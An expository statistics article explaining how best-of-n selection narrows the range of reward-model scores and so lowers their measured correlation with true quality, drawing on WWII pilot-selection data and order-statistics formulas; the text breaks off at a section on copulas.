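# Restriction of range in best-of-n selection: how far a reward model's correlation with quality can be trusted

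## Best-of-n selection and the correlation used to judge a reward model

Best-of-n selection gets better answers from a language model without retraining it. For each prompt, the system draws n outputs from the model, scores each with a second model, and returns the highest-scoring one. Engineers also call this rejection sampling or reranking. They can use it to answer users or to produce training data. Meta, for example, fine-tuned its Llama 2 models on outputs selected this way.

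The scorer is usually a reward model, a network that predicts how good an output is. Before relying on one, developers commonly check how well its scores correlate with quality on unselected outputs. But users see only the outputs that scored highest. Scores vary less within that group, which by itself lowers the correlation there. Statisticians call this effect restriction of range.

### One prompt, four answers

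*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) uses an example in which a model writes four answers to a question. Their quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. The scores in the table are invented to go with these values.

| Answer | Score from the reward model | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1 | 0.90 |
| B | 2.6 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.69 |
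| D | −0.3 | 0.68 |

Best-of-4 returns B because it has the largest score, 2.6, and selection depends only on the scores. This is a bad choice here, since B has quality 0.70, while a random pick would average 0.74 and a perfect selector would have returned A. The reward model ordered five of the six possible pairs correctly, but its one error, scoring B above A, changed which answer was selected.

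The score is the proxy reward, S, which stands in for the true quality, R. The winner is the output that selection keeps. In the general procedure, the n draws are independent and use the same model and prompt. A larger n raises the winner's expected proxy reward, but each extra draw requires another generation. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) aims to manage this trade-off.

Best-of-n selection depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling them all, or applying any other increasing function, leaves the winner unchanged. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) listed this as one advantage of using best-of-n to test a scoring method, and they ran it with n as high as 2,048 on summaries of Reddit posts.

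### Where the scores come from

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and add an output layer that produces a single number. They then collect comparisons. A labeller sees two outputs for the same prompt and marks one as better; Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the usual names for the two, "chosen" and "rejected". Training fits the scores to these choices through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference in scores into a probability:

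P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(S(A) − S(B))))

In the table, B scores 0.5 higher than A, so the reward model predicts that a labeller would choose B about 62% of the time. If the labeller chose A, the training loss for that pair is the negative logarithm of the remaining 38%, or 0.97. Training reduces the loss by raising A's score relative to B's. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding a constant to every score on one prompt would change neither the prediction nor the loss. The zero point can therefore differ arbitrarily between prompts, which is a nuisance when a single correlation includes outputs from many prompts.

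Some teams skip this training and ask a general-purpose language model, called an LLM judge, to grade each output. In best-of-n, the judge has the same role as a reward model. Landesberg's main experiment used GPT-5 as the judge, with grades from 0 to 100.

Either way the score is a proxy. The developer would like to select on true quality, but checking every output by hand costs too much, and the training data are finite and noisy. Stiennon and colleagues took unusual care over their labels, and still their labellers agreed with the researchers on only 77% of a set of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. A deeper difficulty, which the AI developer OpenAI raises in a post on Goodhart's law and then sets aside, is that even human preferences can miss what people really care about. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes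 a target.)

In the model that Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) present in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, nobody ever observes the true reward. Experimenters still need a stand-in for it. On mathematics and coding problems they can check whether the answer is correct. Elsewhere they may collect human ratings, or treat a large reward model as the "gold" standard and train smaller ones to imitate it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did the last of these in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, with a gold model of 6 billion parameters and proxies of between 3 million and 3 billion. Experimenters can then easily compute R for any number of outputs, but R is itself a model's score, so it doesn't reveal what the gold model gets wrong about human preferences.

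### Four measures of agreement

To judge a proxy, a team obtains both S and R for each of m outputs and summarises how well the two agree. Four summaries are common.

Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line. It is the covariance of the two quantities divided by the product of their standard deviations:

r = cov(S, R) / (sd(S) · sd(R))

It runs from −1 to 1, and for the four answers above it is 0.50.

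Spearman rank correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. If d is the gap between an output's rank by S and its rank by R, and there are no ties, then

Spearman = 1 − 6 Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

In the example, A and B swap places and the other two answers keep theirs. The squared rank differences sum to 2, so the rank correlation is 0.80.

Kendall's tau works on pairs. It counts the pairs that S and R put in the same order (C) and those they put in opposite orders (D):

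tau = (C − D) / (m(m − 1)/2)

Five pairs agree and one disagrees, so tau is 4/6, or 0.67.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in the right order, C / (C + D), which is 83% here. Without ties it equals (1 + tau)/2, so it is tau rescaled so that guessing gives 50%.

Spearman correlation, tau and the accuracy depend only on the order of the scores, as best-of-n does, while Pearson correlation also depends on their spacing. If each score in the table is replaced by its exponential, the winner and the three order-based measures stay the same, but Pearson correlation falls from 0.50 to 0.31. A Pearson figure therefore partly reflects the scale used for the reward model's scores.

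The four numbers can be converted into one another if S and R follow a bivariate normal distribution, the two-dimensional bell curve whose single shape parameter is the correlation ρ. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau*, collect the formulas:

Spearman = (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2)

tau = (2/π) arcsin ρ

pairwise accuracy = (1 + tau)/2 = 1/2 + (1/π) arcsin ρ

The formula for tau comes from the differences in S and in R between two outputs drawn at random. Like S and R themselves, these differences are jointly normal with correlation ρ. By Sheppard's theorem, both are positive with probability 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π), and by symmetry both are negative with the same probability. The sum of these two probabilities is the pairwise accuracy, and tau is twice the accuracy minus 1. Spearman's formula uses three outputs, comparing the first with the second on S and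 the first with the third on R. These differences share only the first output, which halves their correlation and puts ρ/2 inside the arcsine.

| ρ | Spearman | tau | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 86% |

A reward model with ρ = 0.7, which most people would call a strong correlation, puts about one in four random pairs in the wrong order. Its tau of 0.49 looks much worse than its Spearman correlation of 0.68, though both describe the same reward model. Comparing one team's tau with another team's Spearman correlation is an easy mistake.

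The Spearman formula is a large-sample limit, and the average correlation in small groups is lower than it predicts. At ρ = 0.7, Xu and colleagues' exact expression gives an average of 0.57 for groups of four outputs. Tau does not have this bias and averages 0.49 for any group size.

The conversions also assume randomly drawn pairs, which published reward model accuracies seldom use. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) describes accuracy on a fixed set of labelled comparisons as the common practice. The people who assemble such a set choose which outputs to compare. In most of RewardBench 2, for example, each prompt comes with one correct answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model scores a point only if it ranks the correct answer first. Guessing therefore earns 25%, and a score of 75% does not translate into ρ = 0.7. The formulas also don't hold when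 R is simply right or wrong, because a variable with only two values is far from normally distributed.

### What a larger n does

Optimisation pressure is how strongly a procedure pushes outputs towards high proxy reward. It grows with n in best-of-n selection, and two calculations show by how much.

The first concerns where winners come from. Give each output a quantile u, the share of the model's outputs on that prompt that score lower. An ordinary output is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The winner's quantile is below u only if all n draws are below u, which happens with probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's quantile:

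n·u^(n−1)

Its mean is n/(n + 1), which is also the probability that the winner outscores one fresh output from the same model. For n = 4 that is 80%. As n grows, the density concentrates near u = 1. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, point out that at n = 64 about half of all winners (47%, by the formula) come from the top 1% of scores. A fault that affected only this top 1% would barely change an average over random outputs but could spoil nearly half of what users receive.

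The second calculation measures how far selection has moved the system from the base model, the language model that supplies the draws. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: take the probability of an output under best-of-n, divide it by the probability under the base model, and average the logarithm of this ratio over winners. At quantile u the ratio is n·u^(n−1), so outputs at the very top become n times as likely as before. The logarithm of the ratio is log n + (n − 1) log u. Among winners log u averages −1/n, which leaves

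KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

| n | Average quantile of the winner | Winners from the top 1% of scores | KL formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 4% | 0.64 |
| 64 | 0.985 | 47% | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | over 99.9% | 5.91 |

OpenAI's post explains these values by comparison with another sampling rule. If a system sampled until an output landed in some fixed set, then returned that output, its KL divergence from the base model would be the negative logarithm of the set's probability. By this measure, best-of-64 is as far from the base model as a rule that accepts only a fixed 4% of outputs.

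Stiennon and colleagues gave the formula in a footnote, and for some years papers treated it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most return the better one every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. Mroueh (2024) gave a second proof in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, along with conditions for equality, which amount to scores being continuous, with zero probability of ties.

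The distinction hardly matters for long outputs with finely graded scores. Beirami and colleagues bound the error by 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely single output. If n = 64 and no output has a probability above one in a billion, the error is less than 0.00001 nats. But the bound assumes that different outputs get different scores. Landesberg's GPT-5 judge used only about 20 distinct values, and with so few values the true divergence can be well below the formula's value.

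Best-of-n applies optimisation pressure gently because KL grows with the logarithm of n. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights to raise the proxy reward, typically reached about 10 nats on tasks such as summarisation before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n would need n of around 60,000 to reach the same KL. This comparison is rough, since Gao and colleagues found that KL increases at very different rates under the two methods and advise against using it to compare them. Within best-of-n, KL is a serviceable measure of the pressure that a given n applies.

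Suppose a team is about to deploy best-of-64. It draws a few thousand outputs at random, pays for quality labels and finds a correlation of 0.7. Most people would be satisfied with that; according to Landesberg, teams often assume that a judge with a correlation of around 0.5 is safe to optimise against. But only one in a hundred of the sampled outputs had a score in the top 1%, whereas nearly half of the outputs that users see after deployment will have one. What can the team infer about those outputs from a correlation measured on the random sample?

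## How selection on a score lowers its correlation with quality

If quality rises linearly with the score, with the same scatter at every score, the correlation among the team's best-of-64 winners will be about 0.4. Restriction of range alone can lower the correlation from 0.7 to this level, even if the reward model is no worse on these outputs than on the others.

Restriction of range is the change in a correlation when selection leaves a group with less varied scores. Small (2017), in *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests*, gives the example of a researcher who studies how age affects athletic performance but samples only students of the usual college age. The researcher would find almost no effect, because the sample contains no toddlers or people in their eighties, who run more slowly than healthy 20-year-olds.

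### From crabs to pilots

In a 1903 paper on evolution, Karl Pearson argued that natural selection must alter the correlation between two organs, and derived formulas for the change, assuming that the measurements follow normal distributions. Some biologists had hoped that the correlation would be the same in every race of a species and so could identify the species, and measurements of crabs at first seemed to support this. Glaisher (1902), in a referee's report for the Royal Society, complained that the questions did not need so much mathematics. The case that matters for best-of-n does take only a few lines.

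Psychologists met the same problem when they began choosing people by test scores. An employer who hires only high scorers never finds out how the low scorers would have done. The US Army Air Forces faced this on a large scale during the Second World War. Applicants for aircrew training took a written qualifying examination and then a battery of aptitude tests. Psychologists combined the results into a "pilot stanine", a score from 1 to 9 that predicted success well. According to the Army Air Forces booklet *Stanines*, a man with a stanine of 1 had a 77% chance of failing primary pilot training, compared with 4% for a man with a 9.

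Rising minimum scores eventually disqualified about 70% of the men who took the aptitude tests, so the psychologists could no longer observe how such men would perform. They had Pearson's formulas, but those rest on assumptions, so in 1943 they arranged to train a group without screening for aptitude. Robert Thorndike, a psychologist in the programme, described the experiment in a chapter of *The Classification Program*, edited by DuBois (1947). He wanted to check the assumptions, and he also thought a record of actual results would persuade laymen better than a calculation.

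Between August and October 1943, selected examining boards offered applicants the chance to skip a college course and start flying sooner. The boards accepted every volunteer who passed the physical examination, regardless of his score on the written one. The men then took the same aptitude tests as everyone else, but clerks left their scores, called stanines, off their service records so that the flying schools would not see them. Of the 1,311 men who joined the group, only about 20% graduated from pilot training.

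Thorndike (1947), in *Problems and Techniques*, compared the correlations between test scores and success in training for 1,036 men from the experimental group with those for the 136 of them who would have met the standards in force at the end of the war. Those standards required a pass in the qualifying examination and a pilot stanine of at least 7.

| Score | All 1,036 men | The 136 who would have qualified |
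|---|---|---|
| Pilot stanine | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| General Information | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Instrument Comprehension | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Mechanical Principles | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Complex Coordination | 0.40 | −0.03 |
| Arithmetic Reasoning | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Finger Dexterity | 0.18 | 0.00 |

These are biserial correlations, which use records of whether each man passed or failed to estimate how strongly the score would correlate with a continuous measure of success.

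The left-hand column shows that the stanine was very good at its job, which was to separate likely pilots from unlikely ones among all applicants. An officer who saw only the right-hand column would have thought it a poor test and some of its components useless. Thorndike warned that 136 men are too few for the exact values to matter much. The drop from 0.64 to 0.18 has become the usual illustration of restriction of range, but the formula below shows that it is probably larger than the restriction alone would produce.

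### Why the correlation falls

Put the proxy reward S and the true quality R in standard units, so that over random outputs each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If average quality rises in a straight line with the score, then

R = ρS + √(1 − ρ²)·e

Here e is the part of quality that the score doesn't measure. It has mean 0, variance 1, and is independent of S. The two multipliers give R a variance of ρ² + (1 − ρ²) = 1 and a correlation of ρ with S. For a reward model with ρ = 0.7, the equation is R = 0.7S + 0.71e. The 0.71 is the residual spread, the standard deviation of true quality among outputs with the same score.

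Now select some outputs by S alone, and call the variance of S among them v. Selection has changed the distribution of S, but it has not touched e, because e is independent of the only thing that selection used. Among the selected outputs, therefore,

variance of R = ρ²v + 1 − ρ²

covariance of S and R = ρv

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the new correlation:

ρv / (√v · √(ρ²v + 1 − ρ²)) = ρ√v / √(ρ²v + 1 − ρ²)

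With v = 1 the formula returns ρ. If selection halves the standard deviation of the scores, v is 0.25, and a correlation of 0.7 becomes 0.35/√0.6325, or 0.44.

The variance of true quality, R, is the sum of ρ²v, which comes from the score, and 1 − ρ², which comes from the score's errors. Selection shrinks only the first part, so the variance of R never falls below 1 − ρ², however narrow the range of scores becomes. For ρ = 0.7, that minimum is 0.51, and differences in score account for 49% of the variance in quality among random outputs. When selection reduces v to 0.25, they account for only 19%, although the errors are as large as before.

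The slope of the line does not change either. It is the covariance divided by the variance of S, ρv/v = ρ. If two selected outputs differ by one unit of score, their expected difference in quality is 0.7, just as it would be for two random outputs, but selected outputs seldom differ by that much. So the correlation among selected outputs can be low even if a given difference in score corresponds to the same expected difference in quality at the top as elsewhere.

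The formula can be tested on real scores from American college admissions tests. *Direct Selection*, a chapter in an online statistics textbook, uses data from 668 people who took both the SAT and the ACT. The correlation between the two tests is 0.66 in the full sample and 0.43 among people who scored above 1200 on the SAT. The cut reduces the standard deviation of SAT scores to 51% of its original value. With v = 0.51², the formula gives a correlation of 0.41, close to the observed 0.43.

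Tighter selection generally lowers both v and the correlation. *Correction for Range Restriction* (Carretta and Ree, 2021) describes a study by Held and Foley that varied the share of applicants accepted from 100% down to 10%. The correlation between aptitude scores and later performance fell steadily as the share shrank.

The formula also applies when selection raises the correlation. If a team tests only outputs with very high or very low scores and leaves out the middle, v is larger than 1. Dropping the middle 38% of a normal distribution raises the standard deviation of the scores by about a quarter, which would raise a correlation of ρ = 0.7 in a random sample to 0.78. Carretta and Ree call this range enhancement.

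For the pilots, the formula predicts a smaller fall than Thorndike observed. The strict standards excluded 87% of the men. If stanines were normally distributed and the psychologists had kept the 13% with the highest stanines, v would be about 0.19, and a correlation of 0.64 would fall to about 0.34. Thorndike observed 0.18. Chance could explain much of the gap, since a biserial correlation from 136 men has a standard error of roughly 0.1. The standards also used the qualifying examination, and Thorndike noted that Pearson's formulas do not strictly apply to biserial correlations.

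### The winner's quality

Moving from pilots to best-of-n requires a value of v for winners. The winners' correlation is the correlation between S and R across the winners of best-of-n runs on many prompts. Its v is the variance of the largest of n scores.

In a set of n pairs (X, Y), statisticians call the Y paired with the largest X the concomitant of the maximum. *On the relation between extremal dependence and concomitants* (2023) gives an example in which the third X is the largest, so the concomitant is the third Y, whether or not it is the largest Y. Each lower-ranked X also has a concomitant, defined the same way. In best-of-n, X is the proxy reward and Y is the true quality, so the concomitant of the maximum is the quality of the output that the user receives.

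David and Bhattacharya introduced the concept in papers from 1973 and 1974, according to *The Borel-Cantelli Lemma for Markov Sequences of Events* (2013). Its uses include selection by an imperfect measure. *Conditional Limits of W_p scale Mixture Distributions* (2008) lists selection procedures first among the applications and refers readers to David and Nagaraja's book *Order Statistics* for details.

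When S and R are jointly normal, the results are short. Let m be the mean and v the variance of the largest of n standard normal draws. Then for the winner

mean of R = ρm

variance of R = 1 − ρ² + ρ²v

*Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (Pham, 2020) states both formulas and credits them to David and Galambos. Its variance formula is the one derived above. Computing m and v numerically for ρ = 0.7 gives the following values, in units of the random outputs' standard deviations or the squares of those standard deviations.

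| n | Winner's mean score (m) | Variance of winners' scores (v) | Winners' correlation | Winner's mean true quality | Standard deviation of winners' quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 1.08 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 1.76 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 2.27 | 0.76 |

Under this model, every increase in n raises the winner's expected quality even as it lowers the correlation. Going from one draw to a thousand cuts the correlation by more than half but improves the average winner by 2.27 standard deviations. At n = 100, only about one winner in a hundred is worse than the average random output. A fall in the correlation from 0.70 to 0.39 therefore doesn't mean that selection has stopped helping.

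For n = 100, the low correlation means that the score only weakly indicates which prompts received an especially good answer. The standard deviation of winners' scores is about 0.43. A winner whose score is one such standard deviation above the winners' average has an expected quality 0.30 higher than the average winner's, while the residual standard deviation of quality is 0.71. The score accounts for 15% of the variance in quality among winners, compared with 49% among random outputs.

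For the team with best-of-64, m is 2.34. The average winner has quality 1.64, and the winners' correlation is about 0.4.

Selection lowers the correlation proportionally less for a stronger reward model. At n = 100, a random-sample correlation of 0.9 falls to 0.66, about three quarters of its original size, while 0.5 falls to 0.24 and 0.3 to 0.13. When ρ is small, the residual term accounts for most of the variance of R even before selection, so the winners' correlation is close to ρ√v. Under the normal model, a judge with a correlation of 0.5, the level that teams often trust, would look almost useless among best-of-100 winners, although the average winner would still have quality 1.25.

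As n grows without limit, v and the winners' correlation both go to zero, but very slowly. According to Pham, v shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/log n. Even a million draws per prompt would leave a correlation of about 0.24. The mean score grows without limit, roughly as √(2 log n), but this approximation is crude at ordinary values of n. For n = 100 it gives 3.03, while the true figure is 2.51. The standard deviation of winners' quality approaches √(1 − ρ²), which is 0.71 in the table's example.

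Pham uses this combination of a growing mean and a stable spread to find, among many stored vectors, the one with the largest inner product with a query. The method projects the query and the stored vectors onto many random directions and keeps only the few directions in which the query's projection is most extreme. In the direction where the query's projection is largest, a stored vector's projection is a concomitant. Its mean is proportional to the inner product and grows with the number of directions, while its error stays about the same size, so the estimate of the inner product becomes more accurate. The method works because of this growing mean, even though the correlation between the two projections is low at that extreme.

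### Winners and the top of one pool

The top-scoring 1% of a large pool of outputs for a prompt differs from a set of best-of-100 winners. If scores are normally distributed, v is about 0.10 for the top 1%, a little over half its value for winners, so a correlation of 0.7 falls to 0.29, compared with 0.39 among winners. Mean quality is also slightly higher in the top 1%, at 1.87 instead of 1.76.

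In best-of-100 selection, a batch may contain no output from the top 1% of the pool. The chance that all 100 draws fall below that cut-off is 0.99 to the power 100, or 37%. The winners of those batches score below the cut-off, so winners' scores span a wider range than scores in the top 1%. A team that used the correlation in the top 1% as an estimate for winners would therefore underestimate the winners' correlation, even though the reward model and the pool of outputs are the same.

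This difference also matters when reading older work on restriction of range. Employers and universities usually select applicants with something like a cut-off, and published tables of v for a given share of accepted applicants describe that case. For best-of-n, the right quantity is the variance of a maximum.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula for the correlation assumes that average quality rises in a straight line with S and that the spread of quality around that line is the same at every value of S. Pearson assumed normal distributions, which satisfy both conditions, but the formula does not require them. *On the Effect of Range Restriction on Coefficient Estimation* describes the result as a theorem that holds under these two conditions, and says that Pearson first demonstrated the theorem and Lawley strengthened it in 1943. Either condition can fail at high scores, for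 instance when a reward model scores long or flattering answers higher than their quality justifies. The correlation then changes for a reason other than restriction of range.

The values of v in the table do depend heavily on the scores being normally distributed. If the scores are instead spread evenly between a lower and an upper limit, with the straight line, the constant residual spread and ρ = 0.7 unchanged, nearly all best-of-100 winners score close to the upper limit. v then drops to about 0.001, and the winners' correlation is 0.03. With exponentially distributed scores, which have a long upper tail, the largest of 100 draws varies more than a single draw does, so v is 1.6 and the correlation rises to 0.78.

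Best-of-n doesn't always restrict the range of scores. It does for normal scores and for scores with a ceiling, such as a judge's grades from 0 to 100, but it may not for a reward model that occasionally gives extremely high scores. A team can find v without quality labels by drawing several batches and comparing the variance of the winners' scores with that of random outputs' scores. Rescaling the scores with a nonlinear increasing function would leave the same winners but change v. It would also bend a straight-line relation between score and quality into a curve, so the formula can hold exactly on only one of these scales, apart from changes of units and zero point. Rank measures don't depend on the scale, but selection affects them too.

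Selection must also depend on S alone. Many systems combine several scores, and the correlation of any one of them with quality then changes differently under selection. Suppose a team averages two independent reward model scores, each of which has a correlation of 0.5 with quality, and quality depends on the two equally. The average then has a correlation of 0.71 with quality. Among best-of-100 winners chosen by the average, that correlation falls to 0.39, much as in the table, but the correlation of each individual score falls to 0.16.

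The formula for a single score would not have predicted this. Each score still has a variance of 0.59 among the winners, and entering that as v with ρ = 0.5 gives 0.41. The formula fails because selection has made the two scores depend on each other. An output with a middling score from one reward model can win only if the other rates it very highly, so among winners the two scores have a correlation of −0.69 and tend to offset each other. A team that inspected each score separately might discard a reward model that contributes half of the gain.

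Small simulated a similar arrangement for graduate admissions. Two independent traits each explained a quarter of the variance in students' performance, and the simulated universities admitted the top 23% of applicants. Small found that restriction of range, together with admissions rules that weighted the traits badly, could produce low or even negative correlations between a trait and performance among the admitted students. The pilot data fit the same pattern, since the Army selected on the stanine, a weighted sum of many tests, and several of those tests ended up with correlations near zero.

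Selection on one measure also lowers the correlations between related measures and the outcome. In the experimental group, DuBois's volume compares all the men with those who passed the qualifying examination, a much milder screen that 42% of them failed. A reading test had a correlation of 0.52 with the examination, and its correlation with success fell from 0.31 among all the men to 0.24 among those who passed. A test of rudder control had a correlation of only 0.22 with the examination, and its correlation with success stayed at 0.40. For a reward model, the equivalent would be a filter that removes outputs before best-of-n begins, such as a safety classifier or a length limit. If the filter's decisions are related to S or R, the outputs that pass it are no longer a random sample, and ρ needs to be estimated from those outputs.

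Finally, the calculation assumes that ρ is the same for every prompt and that S and R are standardized within each prompt, by subtracting the mean for that prompt's outputs and dividing by their standard deviation. Raw scores also reflect differences between prompts, because some prompts are easier than others and the zero point of the scores can shift from prompt to prompt. Best-of-n selection does not remove these differences, so if a team pools raw scores from many prompts, the winners' scores can still vary widely, and their correlation with quality can be well above or below the values in the table.

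## What selection does to rank correlation and pairwise accuracy

Restriction of range affects Spearman correlation, Kendall's tau and pairwise accuracy, even though they ignore the scale of the scores, because selection removes the pairs of outputs that are easiest to put in order.

### Close pairs are hard to order

Take two outputs whose scores differ by d, in the standard units of the normal model. Since R = ρS + √(1 − ρ²)·e, the difference in score contributes ρd to the difference in quality. The two error terms are independent, so together they add a random amount with mean 0 and variance 2(1 − ρ²). The output with the higher score is the better one unless this random amount outweighs ρd. The probability of the right order is therefore

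Φ(ρd / √(2(1 − ρ²)))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The formula contains the difference between the scores but not their level. Two winners with a given difference in score are thus as likely to be in the right order as two random outputs with the same difference.

But winners' scores usually differ by less. The table uses ρ = 0.7 and takes the two winners from separate batches of 100.

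| Difference in score (d) | Probability of the right order | Random pairs at least this far apart | Pairs of winners at least this far apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 16% | under 1% |
| 1 | 76% | 48% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 72% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 57% | 86% | 68% |

Averaged over all pairs, accuracy is about 75% for two random outputs and 63% for two winners. Between random outputs and winners, Kendall's tau falls from 0.49 to 0.25 and Spearman correlation from about 0.68 to 0.37. The winners' figures assume that their scores are roughly normal. The largest of 100 normal draws is somewhat skewed towards high values, but this changes the accuracy by less than one percentage point.

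Ranks don't show that selection has narrowed the range of scores, because a thousand winners receive the ranks 1 to 1,000, just as a thousand random outputs do. But the same gap in rank corresponds to a smaller gap in score among the winners, while the errors are as large as they were before selection.

Experimenters often group pairs by their difference in true quality instead. *From Scores to Preferences* (2025) did this for reward models that rate speech. Even the best conventional scoring model misordered at least 40% of the closest pairs, and errors became much rarer as the gap widened. In other tests, accuracy did not rise steadily with the gap. In *Elo-Evolve* (2026), which tested pairwise comparisons for language model alignment, accuracy was 55%, 64%, 64% and 56% for quality gaps of one to four steps. The last figure is based on only 53 pairs, so the final drop may be due to chance.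 *Rewarding DINO* (2026), which concerns a reward model for robots, reports accuracy above 80% over a wide range of gaps and lower accuracy beyond that range. It attributes the drop to expert policies that switch to random actions once they have solved the task.

A curve of pairwise accuracy against quality difference, measured on random pairs, does not apply to winners, even in the normal model. With ρ = 0.7, the reward model correctly orders 76% of random pairs whose quality differs by 1, but only about 65% of pairs of winners with the same difference. Winners have similar scores, so the scores miss most of any large difference in their quality. To get a curve that applies to winners, a team should group pairs by difference in score instead. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) takes a similar approach, choosing pairs of summarisation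 systems by the difference in their automatic scores. For two of the metrics, BERTScore and QAEval, correlations with human judgement were much lower on pairs of systems with similar scores than under the standard calculation.

### Narrow ranges in summaries, speech and images

Narrowing the range of scores can lower agreement between summary metrics even among low-scoring summaries. Researchers at first thought the problem was specific to good summaries, and Peyrard concluded in 2019 that automatic metrics disagree about high-scoring ones. In *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range* (2020), Bhandari, Gour and colleagues divided the scoring range for each document into thirds and recalculated Kendall's tau between metrics within each third. On one collection, tau between BERTScore and a similar metric, MoverScore, was 0.66 over the full range, but 0.30 in the bottom third, 0.40 in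 the middle and 0.33 at the top. The width of the range therefore mattered more than whether the scores in it were high or low. Tau between two close variants of ROUGE, a metric that counts overlapping words, barely changed, from 0.92 overall to at least 0.82 in each third. This fits the earlier result that strong correlations lose proportionally less.

The exact values call for some caution. Bhandari and colleagues grouped summaries by their average score across all the metrics, which by itself lowers the correlations between those metrics, as it did for the two averaged reward models in the previous section. They also dropped values of tau that were not statistically significant, which raises the averages. The values also measure how well the metrics agree with each other rather than with people.

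Ragano, Becerra Martinez and Hines (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, compared quality metrics with human ratings. They tested SSIM, an established measure of how closely an image matches its original, on 180 compressed images that 16 people had rated from 0 to 100. They divided the images at the median rating, then into four groups, and recalculated Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations in the lowest and highest groups. All three differed substantially from their full-range values. The same happened with two speech metrics, PESQ and ViSQOL. On one speech database, PESQ's full-range correlations were 0.84 (Pearson) and 0.90 (Spearman). The normal model predicts that the Pearson correlation would fall to 0.68 within either half and to 0.61 within the top or bottom quarter.

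For images, *REQA* (2022) reports correlations within five bands of human rating. The model HyperIQA had Spearman correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 on three whole datasets, but 0.52, 0.57, 0.56, 0.65 and 0.17 within the bands, from "bad" to "excellent". The end bands contain few images, so the 0.17 is weak evidence that the model fails on excellent ones.

Both image experiments selected on quality, R, but best-of-n selects on the score, S. In the normal model, narrowing either variable lowers the correlation by the same formula. The experiments are good evidence for restriction of range in general, but they don't reproduce best-of-n.

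Ragano and colleagues propose a different index, which counts only pairs whose ratings' 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. It changed little when they narrowed the range. On the speech database above, it was 96% for PESQ, although a tau of 0.73 implies an accuracy of only about 87% over all pairs. The index is steadier because it leaves out uncertain pairs, many of them close in quality. It is useful for comparing metrics across datasets, but it would overstate how well a reward model orders winners.

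### When selection raises a correlation

Selection can also raise a correlation, as it did for the long-tailed scores in the previous section. McGuire (1986), in *The occurrence of an increase in correlation with explicit selection*, credits Levin with showing this in 1972 for selection on a third, unmeasured variable. McGuire extended the result to selection on the predictor itself, using a small dataset in which the predictor had a larger standard deviation in the selected group than among the applicants.

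A correlation can rise even when the spread of scores shrinks. Suppose that a reward model cannot tell bad answers apart but separates good ones well, as in this invented example:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Over all eight answers, the Pearson correlation is 0.82, the Spearman correlation is 0.74, and the reward model orders 23 of the 28 pairs correctly. All five misordered pairs are among the five lowest-scoring answers. If a team keeps only the top four answers, the standard deviation of the scores roughly halves, but the Pearson correlation rises to 0.99 and every pair is in the right order. This happens because each point of score corresponds to a much larger difference in quality at the top. The pair formula doesn't account for this because it assumes the same slope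 everywhere.

The slope can also fall to zero at the top of the score range. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses a proxy equal to the true goal plus an independent error. If the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponentially distributed, then above a certain proxy value, a higher value gives no further information about the goal. The correlation in that range is exactly zero, and a reward model of this kind would order any two outputs there no better than chance, however far apart their scores were. *Image Quality Assessment for Perceptual Image Restoration* (2020) found that the fitted curves for real metrics similarly became almost horizontal for the best images. Some of these metrics still had high Pearson correlations because the poor images dominated the calculation.

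### Upper-tail dependence

Replacing each value with its quantile separates the shape of the relationship between two variables from their scales. The joint distribution of the quantiles, called a copula, determines every rank measure. Two copulas can have the same rank correlation over all outputs but differ greatly among the highest-scoring ones.

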